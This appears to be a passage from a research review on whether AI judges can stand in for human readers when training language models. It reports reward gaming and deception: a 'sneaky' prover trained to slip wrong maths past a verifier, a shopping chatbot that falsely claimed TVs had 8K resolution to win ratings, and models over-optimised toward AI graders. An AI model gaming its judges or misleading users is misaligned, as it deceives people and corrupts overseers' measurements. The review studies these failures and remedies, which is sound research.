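Friedman, Wang and colleagues tested readers directly in a small study, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026). They asked 24 professionals to judge whether GPT-5's explanations of 15 reasoning problems were correct. In seven of the explanations, the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. People caught an estimated 54% of these errors in medium-length explanations, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones, which were still no more than 150 words. The margins of error overlap, and with only seven wrong explanations across three lengths, one or two unusually easy problems could have produced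 the difference.

Readers' preferences do not clearly show harm from reasoning training either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people chose stories by GPT-5 over those by the older GPT-4o about 60% of the time, but chose stories by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 over those by its non-reasoning V3 only 43% of the time. These results also concern enjoyment of stories, which is different from understanding an explanation.

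The missing experiment would give people dense and plain versions of the same information, both written by a current model, and test how well they understood it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who built software with coding agents understood it less well than those who used chatbots, but its questions were about the code, not the models' prose. *HARP* (2026) describes a much closer study, in which participants will read short, medium or long answers from an AI assistant, written for either developers or laypeople, and then answer questions about them. Data collection had not begun when the plan appeared in July 2026.

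## When is an AI reader a good stand-in for a human one?

In some experiments, training a model on an AI judge's scores produced text that people preferred or could check more easily. These experiments differed from the ones that failed in the amount of training, the judge's task, and what constrained the model besides the judge's scores.

### Human and AI feedback compared

The best-known evidence for AI judges comes from models that are now old. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained copies of a small version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful or harmless conversations. They trained one copy using a reward model that had learned from people's choices between pairs of outputs, and another using a reward model that had learned from the largest PaLM 2's choices. People then judged the copies' outputs alongside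 those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| What people judged | Trained on human feedback | Trained on AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: responses rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained versions directly, they had no clear preference. They chose the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation.

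The largest PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78% of the summary pairs. An earlier study estimated that people agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, but this comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. Still, high agreement doesn't seem to have been essential. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, yet people preferred the model trained on its choices to the starting model 68% of the time. For helpful conversation, the researchers used the starting model as its own judge, and people preferred the result 66% of the time.

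Human and AI feedback both made outputs longer, but both trained versions still beat the starting model after an adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues noticed run-on sentences in some summaries from the version trained on AI feedback, while the version trained on human feedback sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author. When annotators ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences between the two versions weren't statistically significant. None of the people who rated the summaries needed them for a purpose of their own.

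*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback for summaries and dialogue. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), however, describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias, and reports that AI feedback has sometimes made answers less correct.

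That difference could matter more as training goes on, because noise makes optimisation less effective, whereas the policy can exploit a consistent bias. In 2023 people compared only the finished models, so the tie doesn't rule out a gap after longer training, like the one that appeared in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### A human check from 2026

More recent evidence comes from Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, who trained models on writing, instruction-following and decision-support prompts without any human ratings. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt before training began. The reward for a response was

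$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the score on the rubric, $s_c$ is the share of exact constraints, such as word limits, that a program found satisfied, and $s_g$ is an LLM judge's overall mark. All three run from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ fell steadily during training, so the overall mark counted for less and less. For prompts with no exact constraints, the researchers left out $s_c$ and divided by $1 + \alpha$.

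One of the policies was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek released in 2025. Three people compared pairs of its responses, one from before training and one from after about 800 training steps, on 150 prompts from public benchmarks. They did not know which response was which. Four LLM judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, compared the same pairs.

| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Untrained policy better |
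|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Four LLM judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

The LLM judges favoured the trained policy more often than people did overall, but mostly because they declared fewer ties. Excluding ties, people favoured it 85% of the time and the LLM judges 83%. In Whitehouse and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, native speakers saw less than half the improvement that an LLM judge did.

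The trained policy won 76 comparisons and lost 13, a difference too large to be chance. However, the three annotators were unpaid volunteers whom the researchers recruited internally. They weren't experts, so they may have missed false claims. Weng and colleagues treat the result as a sanity check rather than a full human evaluation.

The untrained policy also had a lot of room to improve. It scored 2.7 on Arena-Hard-v2.0, where a larger model in the same study scored 30.6 before training. A weak policy can improve a good deal before further optimisation does harm.

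The exact checks probably helped too. When the researchers scored the same responses ten times on prompts with exact constraints, a response switched between above and below average for its group 18.6% of the time without the checks and 11.8% with them. Training encourages above-average responses and discourages the others, so each switch would have reversed the effect of training on that response.

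### Writing for a much weaker model

The strongest evidence that an AI reader can make text more legible to people comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI study used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old, and grade-school maths problems with known answers. It defines a solution as legible if people accept it when it is right and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong solutions.

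For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to check its work.

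This supports Clark and colleagues' argument that rewarding correctness can make text harder to follow. Here, though, the text got longer rather than shorter, and it became harder to follow even without a length penalty.

The alternative was a game between two models. The prover, which is the policy, writes solutions. The verifier, with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is instructed to convince the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role.

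Each round begins with training the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models also use. The examples come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, so they include the tricks that worked before. The researchers then train the prover on the new verifier's scores. Both models start every round from their original weights, and only the verifier's examples change. The prover's reward is

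$$R(x,z) = \begin{cases} a\,\big(V(x,z)-\bar V\big) & \text{if } V(x,z) > \bar V \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $V(x,z)$ is the verifier's score for solution $z$ to problem $x$, and $\bar V$ is its average score for a batch of attempts in the same role. The number $a$ is 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the average score is 0.5. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 2 earns 1.5, a wrong one with the same score earns −1.5, and a correct one that scores 0.4 earns −1. The helpful prover therefore has to be right and show it in a way that a much weaker model can follow.

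In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, the arithmetic was right, but the solution used five times Aliya's age for Shawna instead of three times, which gave 75. Someone reading quickly is much more likely to miss the second error.

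### What people could check

In the main human test, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. They had to judge whether the whole solution was right, not just the final answer, and they received no feedback. They were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. By the last round, they could check its solutions as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

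Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people. They also report that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

A person who can spot a mistake in 45 seconds may still not understand the method well enough to use it. The game's guarantees also assume an ideal verifier. The researchers prove that, if a prover could follow any strategy, the game has a stable outcome exactly when the helpful prover is always right and always believed, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. No trained model meets those conditions, and people fall short too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that they can get a check wrong even when told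 exactly what to check. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) argue that this form of the game has important theoretical limitations.

The results depended on the verifier's size. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. A prover trained against a verifier that small, when asked about Shawna's father, repeatedly said it would define "useful concepts" and then gave his age as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow. The researchers suspect this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

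A weak judge alone wasn't enough. In another version, the prover was assigned no role and was trained only to maximise the verifier's score, as in ordinary training on a reward model. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy didn't clearly improve. This result also comes from the flawed pilot.

In a third version, the reward put fitting the assigned role ahead of persuading the verifier, so a solution that didn't fit its role always got the lowest reward. The helpful and sneaky provers then developed styles so different that a tiny model could tell them apart. The researchers think the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of looking for errors in the maths.

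### The cost in accuracy

OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost to legibility a "legibility tax". They thought this result might overstate the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and an explanation for somebody else. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

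Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with small open models from 2023 and 2024. Their translator rewrote a solver's work for a smaller verifier to check. It earned a reward when the verifier found a correct solution convincing, and a penalty whenever it changed the solver's answer. They tested each version on 1,024 school maths problems:

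| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Original prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The original game again lowered accuracy, but the loss almost disappeared when a separate model wrote the explanation. The original game may also have scored low partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

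Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could follow the results. They report only that the translator's text generally became shorter and more structured, so their work doesn't replicate the main finding about human readers. The translator also keeps the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was for 43% of these problems. A clear write-up of a wrong answer helps readers only if it makes the mistake easier to find.

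### Choosing between similar answers

An AI judge that is useful for comparing models across thousands of prompts can still be poor at choosing one answer for one person. In Landesberg's best-of-n experiment, GPT-5's scores matched the reference scores much less closely among responses to the same prompt than overall. It picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

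Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. A judge that mainly detects which questions tend to get good answers doesn't help someone with a single question.

Ties made it harder to pick the best response. GPT-5 gave the same score to 66.5% of the pairs of similar responses, while the reference scores tied on only 16.1%. In an example from the paper, four answers have a true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge scores them all equally, the pick is random and its average quality is 0.74.

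GPT-5 could often tell which of two responses was better when asked to compare them directly, even if it had given them the same score. In 3,662 pairs where its scores had tied but the reference scores hadn't, it nearly always picked a winner, and 78.5% of those choices were right. It was right 66.3% of the time when the difference in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large. Landesberg found that direct comparison didn't always keep its advantage with four responses instead of two.

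The experiment compared two sets of scores, and Landesberg used the reference scores supplied with the data rather than reconstructing them from people's votes. It also involved no training. But many reinforcement-learning methods, including Weng and colleagues', compare responses to the same prompt, which is the kind of judgement where GPT-5's scores were weakest. This may be one reason why Liu and colleagues' agreement figures didn't predict the results of training.

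### When a judge grades what it helped to build

Laura Dietz, who studies information retrieval at the University of New Hampshire, distinguishes two uses of an LLM judge in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*. Developers can use a judge to improve a search system, for example by reordering its results or filtering its training data. Evaluators can use the same kind of judge to rank finished systems. According to Dietz, the improvements from the first use hold up when people assess the results afterwards.

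An AI judge becomes a less reliable stand-in for human readers when developers and evaluators both rely on it. Evaluators first check that the judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the judge's preferences into new systems, which it scores highly partly because they match those preferences. The resulting loss of reliability can't be seen from the judge's ranking alone.

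Dietz illustrates this with BM25, an old keyword-search method. If an evaluator defined the relevant documents as the first 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score even if its results were bad.

Using several judges, or judges from different companies, doesn't solve the problem for long, because developers can train on those judges too. Dietz recommends collecting new human judgements on the current systems in every round of evaluation. This helps because developers can't have trained on judgements that nobody has made yet. Dietz's own reason, that human judgement stays outside the process of optimisation, is a little too optimistic, since Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for the preferences of human voters, and reward models are built to copy people's choices.

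Circular judging distorts the measurement, and it harms the text only if developers then choose worse systems because of it. The piece gives no figures for how often that happens.

Hand grading can reveal differences that automatic measures miss. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% in the hand grading, 17 points below Fable.

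These graders were more like real readers than most raters are, because they knew what the work was for, but they judged only one organisation's tasks. The gap is also not a direct test of AI judges, since an index of benchmarks can miss useful qualities whether people or models do the scoring.

Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Such a model would judge poorly whether its own draft needed rewriting, and training on its verdicts could reinforce faults that a human colleague would have corrected.

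Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view of Astra from using it and reading other people's reactions. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he wrote that the model seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with". Together with Epoch's grades, these remarks make it reasonable to suspect that AI judges caused the problem, though neither remark establishes it.

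### Conditions for a good stand-in

AI readers seem to work best when something other than the judge can check whether the text is correct. In the prover-verifier game, an answer key determined whether the prover's answers were correct, and the verifier influenced only how the prover explained them. This probably explains why a weak judge helped there but did harm in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, where the judge also had to decide whether the answer contained the right facts. Weng and colleagues' word limits and format checks partly served the same purpose as the answer key.

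The judge should also have trouble with the same text as human readers. A judge as capable as the policy can follow a dense argument, so it doesn't reward the policy for writing a plainer one. However, a small model's limits differ from a person's. It may fail at arithmetic that most adults find easy, and it doesn't get bored by repetition. Kirchner and colleagues found that the two sets of limits overlapped enough for school maths, but they may not for other subjects.

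The case for keeping the judge independent of the model being trained is mixed. Lee and colleagues' model improved with its own starting version as the judge, and Dietz accepts that building a judge into a system can make it better. Independence matters more for checking whether the training worked. A developer who uses the same judge for training and evaluation could see scores rise without being able to tell whether the answers had improved or had only moved closer to what that judge scores highly.

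Most of the favourable results also involved fairly modest optimisation. Lee and colleagues compared models after a single course of training, and Weng and colleagues started with a weak policy. In the prover-verifier game, people's accuracy improved over several rounds, but the prover was reset to its original weights each round and faced a verifier already exposed to its earlier tricks. A policy trained for a thousand steps against a fixed judge has far more opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

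A worked solution to a school maths problem meets these conditions fairly well. Judith Miller's question about her anion gap is harder. A program could check the number against the laboratory's reference range, but it couldn't check whether the explanation made sense to her. A judge that already understood the term wouldn't notice if the answer failed to define it. A smaller model with little medical knowledge might be a better test reader for that answer, as long as something else checked the medical content.

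## What makes models write better for people?

Pairing a model with a much weaker reader made maths solutions easier for people to check, but the method relied on an answer key. For prose without one, developers can correct the judge's scores, limit how hard they train on those scores, build a better judge, collect feedback after readers have acted, or have a model rewrite the text for people. Researchers have tried only some of these on human readers.

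### Taking length and style out of the score

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, has an LLM judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Models could win more often just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the result would be if both answers were the same length. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

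$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is how much longer its answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

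Suppose a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with $\theta = -0.4$, and $\phi = 1$. If its answers are one standard deviation longer, the judge prefers them 59% of the time on an average instruction. Without the length term, it would prefer them 40% of the time.

Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before correction for length, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% afterwards. Across 38 models, the correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the public's votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, an increase just short of statistical significance. This gives the correction some support, but only for ranking whole models.

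Developers could still inflate the corrected score. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge preferred these answers to the baseline's only 3.7% of the time, but the correction raised the figure to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to length. Limiting how much the correction could attribute to length lowered the figure to 12.2%.

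Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the same idea to human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula behind the site's ranking. They divided each difference by the total for the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between 500 and 520. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell below most leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

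Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone to the factors its ranking corrects for. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for Arena's human votes dropped in the corrected ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking based on human votes, which also corrects for how long answers take to load.

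Li and colleagues acknowledge that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and that their formula can't separate the two effects. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that length affects AI judges' verdicts through the amount of information in an answer. Correcting a ranking helps readers only if developers then use the corrected score to choose or train models. Bharadwaj and colleagues affected the training signal more directly by retraining the reward model on altered pairs.

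### Limiting the optimisation

KL penalties and early stopping hold back good changes along with bad ones, and neither corrects the judge's mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold-standard score fell despite a KL penalty.

Stopping early also requires a reliable sign of when to stop. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations, then checked them with two AI evaluators. One was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the reward models that had scored the policies. The other, PaLM 2, had not been trained on those data, and it detected more over-optimisation. A developer who relied on the larger reward model could therefore have trained for too long. Regular human grading would probably be a safer guide.

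The main remedy that Eisenstein and colleagues tested was an ensemble that combines the scores of five reward models. If four models give an off-topic answer −1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 3, the median is still −1. Ensembles worked best when each model was pretrained separately, because models that shared their pretraining made more of the same mistakes. When reward models were used to choose among sampled summaries, the larger reward model scored the ensemble's choice higher than the starting model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single model's choice.

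A median doesn't help if all five models make the same mistake. A model trained on an ensemble wrote about half of its conversational answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because saying less leaves less to get wrong. Only AI evaluators judged the results, so the study doesn't show how much human readers would have minded.

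Training five models from scratch is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper versions, in which the reward models share most of their parameters or developers average several into one. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' findings on shared pretraining, the reward models in these versions may have more mistakes in common.

### Judges that learn from expert editors

If no single AI judge can recognise good writing, combining several won't fix that. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested this ability in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* by combining five collections of comparisons into the Writing Quality Benchmark, with 4,729 judgements. Experts made the judgements in four of the collections, while the largest consists of public votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often several judges chose the same text as people did, where guessing would score 50%.

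| Judge | Human or AI passage | AI draft or expert's edit | Acclaimed author or student imitator | Public votes | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| o3 (OpenAI reasoning model) | 67.7% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Skywork (general reward model) | 90.3% | 54.2% | 34.0% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Writing Quality Reward Model | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |

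GPT-4o nearly always preferred the AI passage to the human one. Two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 51.7% and 46.0%. Skywork scored 93% on RewardBench, so a high score on a general test of reward models is little evidence that a model can judge prose. These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the Writing Quality Reward Model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and experts' edits of them. It learned to pick the edited version and to predict each version's quality score from 1 to 10.

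Much of the reward model's lead comes from telling human and AI writing apart, which the AI detector Pangram did perfectly on the same passages. Without those passages, the reward model would average 67.9% and o3 63.5%. The reward model did no better than chance at predicting the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors, so it appears to have learned what expert editors value rather than what the public votes for.

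The researchers also trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to edit drafts by finding and rewriting weak phrases, such as clichés. They produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing, and the reward model picked the best version of each. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each text, with 1 as the best. The original drafts averaged 2.26, randomly chosen edits 2.09 and the reward model's choices 1.58, so choosing well among the edits improved the ranking more than editing alone. The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores were more than one point apart.

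This is good evidence that a better judge can improve prose by professional standards. But picking the best of 20 edits is mild optimisation, and a policy trained for hundreds of steps on this reward model might learn to exploit its mistakes. The experts also ranked the passages for quality without needing them for anything, so their rankings may not reflect how useful the passages would be to readers who did.

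Users can also help by giving the model more material in the prompt. The models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 with prompts of about 30 words, and the newest models scored around 7 with prompts of about 180 words. These scores came from a retrained version of the reward model, so they don't show that human readers preferred the results.

### Getting more from human labels

An AI judge can learn more from people's reasons for a choice than from the choice alone. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used data in which annotators explained each preference in a sentence or two. The same model served as teacher and student. The teacher was given the explanation, and the student learned to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions without it. When one annotator had called an answer "difficult to read",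 the teacher chose readability as a criterion with near certainty.

On subjective tasks, the resulting judges agreed with existing labels 2 to 9 percentage points more often than judges trained only on the final choice. However, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, such agreement didn't predict how well a judge would work when used to train a model.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, combined a few human labels with many from an AI judge whose bias they estimated. In simplified form, their model is

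$$P(\text{judge prefers A to B}) = \sigma(h + b)$$

where $h$ is the strength of people's preference for A and $b$ is the judge's bias towards A. Suppose that the judge chooses A 75% of the time, so that $h + b$ is 1.1. If 0.7 of this is bias, perhaps because A is longer, then $h$ is 0.4 and people would choose A only 60% of the time.

If the longer answer were also the better one in every pair, it would be impossible to tell from AI labels alone whether the AI preferred length or quality. Du and colleagues' method therefore picks pairs that help distinguish bias from human preference, giving priority to preferences that would change what a policy writes.

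A test of the method on past Chatbot Arena votes used 17 AI judges, 32 to 512 new human labels, and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. Compared with a version that ignored bias when choosing pairs, the method reduced the estimated loss from learning the wrong preferences by 29.1%. But its accuracy in predicting people's choices was 58.27%, barely different from 58.21% for that version and 58.22% for choosing pairs at random.

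The accuracy figures are a more direct test than the estimated loss, which measures distance from another model of human preferences. The human budgets leave out 8,575 earlier comparisons, labelled by both humans and AI, that the researchers used to learn how the judges are biased. A developer starting without such data would need many more human labels than the budgets include.

### Feedback after the outcome

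Even a judge that predicts ratings perfectly doesn't measure what happens when someone relies on the text. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed the judge an outcome before it gave feedback. Their chatbot advised shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shoppers had to ask about them.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shoppers and chose one conversation from each pair. In ordinary training, it chose as soon as the conversations ended. In the alternative, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the item it had bought met its requirement.

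Anyone who rates advice immediately has to predict how well it will work, and the chatbot can make that prediction more favourable by exaggerating. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. If the rating is instead given after a simulated outcome, a false claim can't make a bad purchase look good, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claims about the product.

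Two hundred people then shopped with the help of 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbots trained in these two ways. Each person scored −1 for buying an item that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. If they bought a suitable item, their score was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price they paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest cost $600 would score 0.75.

| Average result for shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
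|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were similar, although one led to far worse decisions. An AI judge supplied the training feedback for both, so the improvement came from the information available to the judge rather than from replacing it with a person.

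The shop is easy to simulate because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Judith Miller's doctor took four weeks to settle her question, and a model would have to predict the course of her care to simulate that outcome. The experiment also tested honesty more than clarity. A dense but truthful answer might have done just as well if the shoppers could understand it.

### Rewards for being understood

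A developer could reward clarity by testing a reader's understanding instead of asking for a rating. A simulated reader would see only an explanation written by the model being trained and answer questions about it, and the model would earn a reward for each question the reader got right. The questions would have to vary, or the model could learn to cover the expected ones and little else.

The main difficulty is that the model simulating a reader may already have the information an explanation leaves out. Withholding information from a model is easier than removing what it has already learned. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers had to rely on the chatbot because they weren't shown the products' features. A developer could also give a coding agent's report to a model without access to the session, which should expose references to private notes. But that model might still easily process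 sentences that are too dense for a person.

*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) bases a reward on the uniform information density hypothesis. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the hypothesis is that people prefer to spread surprisal evenly, for example by keeping the optional "that" which Clark and colleagues' models learned to drop.

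Li and Xu's reward penalises abrupt changes in surprisal. For three consecutive tokens with log-probabilities $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$, the penalty is roughly $|\ell_1 + \ell_3 - 2\ell_2|$. Log-probabilities of −2, −4 and −6 give 0, because the change is steady, while −2, −8 and −2 give 12.

Rewarding evenness across the whole text as well, as the original hypothesis suggests, cut Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 45.8% to 21.0%. When the researchers instead rewarded variation across the whole text and penalised only the abrupt changes, the win rate rose to 63.2%. SimPO, an existing training method, reached 60.8% on the same test but outperformed this approach on some others.

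The researchers also report that their model was better than SimPO at predicting "that" where it smooths the flow of information. Their model favoured the word in 676 such places and SimPO in 617, but each model's own probabilities determined which places counted. The success rates were almost the same, at 78.0% of 867 places for their model and 77.3% of 798 for SimPO. A reward model labelled the training data and LLM judges scored the benchmarks, so the results don't show that people found the text easier to read.

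### One text for models and another for people

Kernion says Anthropic balanced rewards for different audiences for Opus 5.5. A developer could instead have the model write dense notes for other models and then a plain version for the user. Each text could have its own reward, so the plain version could include a definition that helps a person even if a model wouldn't need it.

Kim and Lee's translator shows that a separate explanation need not reduce accuracy in maths. For prose, the main danger is a change in meaning. Shortening "a low anion gap is usually a laboratory error" to "a low anion gap is a laboratory error" makes the sentence easier to read but could stop someone from asking about a real problem. Some of the ChatGPT radiology summaries in the Colorado study had a similar fault.

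Chakrabarty and colleagues' editing model reduces the risk of losing facts by replacing only selected phrases. But the experts ranked its versions for overall quality, which is a poor check on whether every fact was kept. A developer could extend Kim and Lee's penalty for changed answers to prose by having another model compare the claims in the original and edited text, including qualifiers such as "usually". That model could make mistakes too, as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did when they credited answers with claims that weren't in them.

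Separate texts for models and people also make it harder for users to see what the models are acting on. If the plain version misdescribes a plan, a user may approve something different from what the models then do. Keeping the original available would help specialists, but most readers can't follow it.

### What the remedies cost

The remedies differ in cost and in whether they narrow the gap between judge and rater or the gap between rater and reader.

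| Remedy | Main cost | Gap it could narrow | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length control | Fitting a formula to existing verdicts | Judge and rater | Public votes on whole models |
| Style control of human votes | Fitting a formula to existing votes | Rater and reader, if readers don't benefit from the style | None on what helps readers |
| KL penalty or early stopping | Some lost improvement, plus regular checks | Judge and rater | None in these experiments |
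| Ensemble | Training and running several reward models | Judge and rater | None in this experiment |
| Judge trained on expert edits | Professional editing and ranking | Judge and rater | Nine professional writers |
| Human labels combined with AI labels | New labels, plus thousands of earlier ones | Judge and rater | Past public votes |
| Feedback after the outcome | Simulating decisions and their results | Rater and reader | 200 shoppers |
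| Reward for even surprisal | Little beyond ordinary preference training | Rater and reader, if the theory holds | None |
| Separate text for people | Writing and checking a second text | Either, depending on its reward | Expert rankings of edited prose |

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts 100 dollars to rank every ten sets of three versions, or about 3,000 dollars for all 300 rankings. At that price, experts can help train and check a judge, but they can't grade the million or more responses in a long training run. Simulating outcomes only requires more use of a model, so this feedback could cover a whole run wherever the simulation is reliable.

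Spending more on ratings does little to help readers if the ratings predict usefulness as poorly as users' votes did in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. Watching people use a text isn't necessarily more expensive than asking experts to rate it. Each recorded use of a plan in Balepur and colleagues' experiment cost about a tenth of what Chakrabarty and colleagues paid for a ranking.
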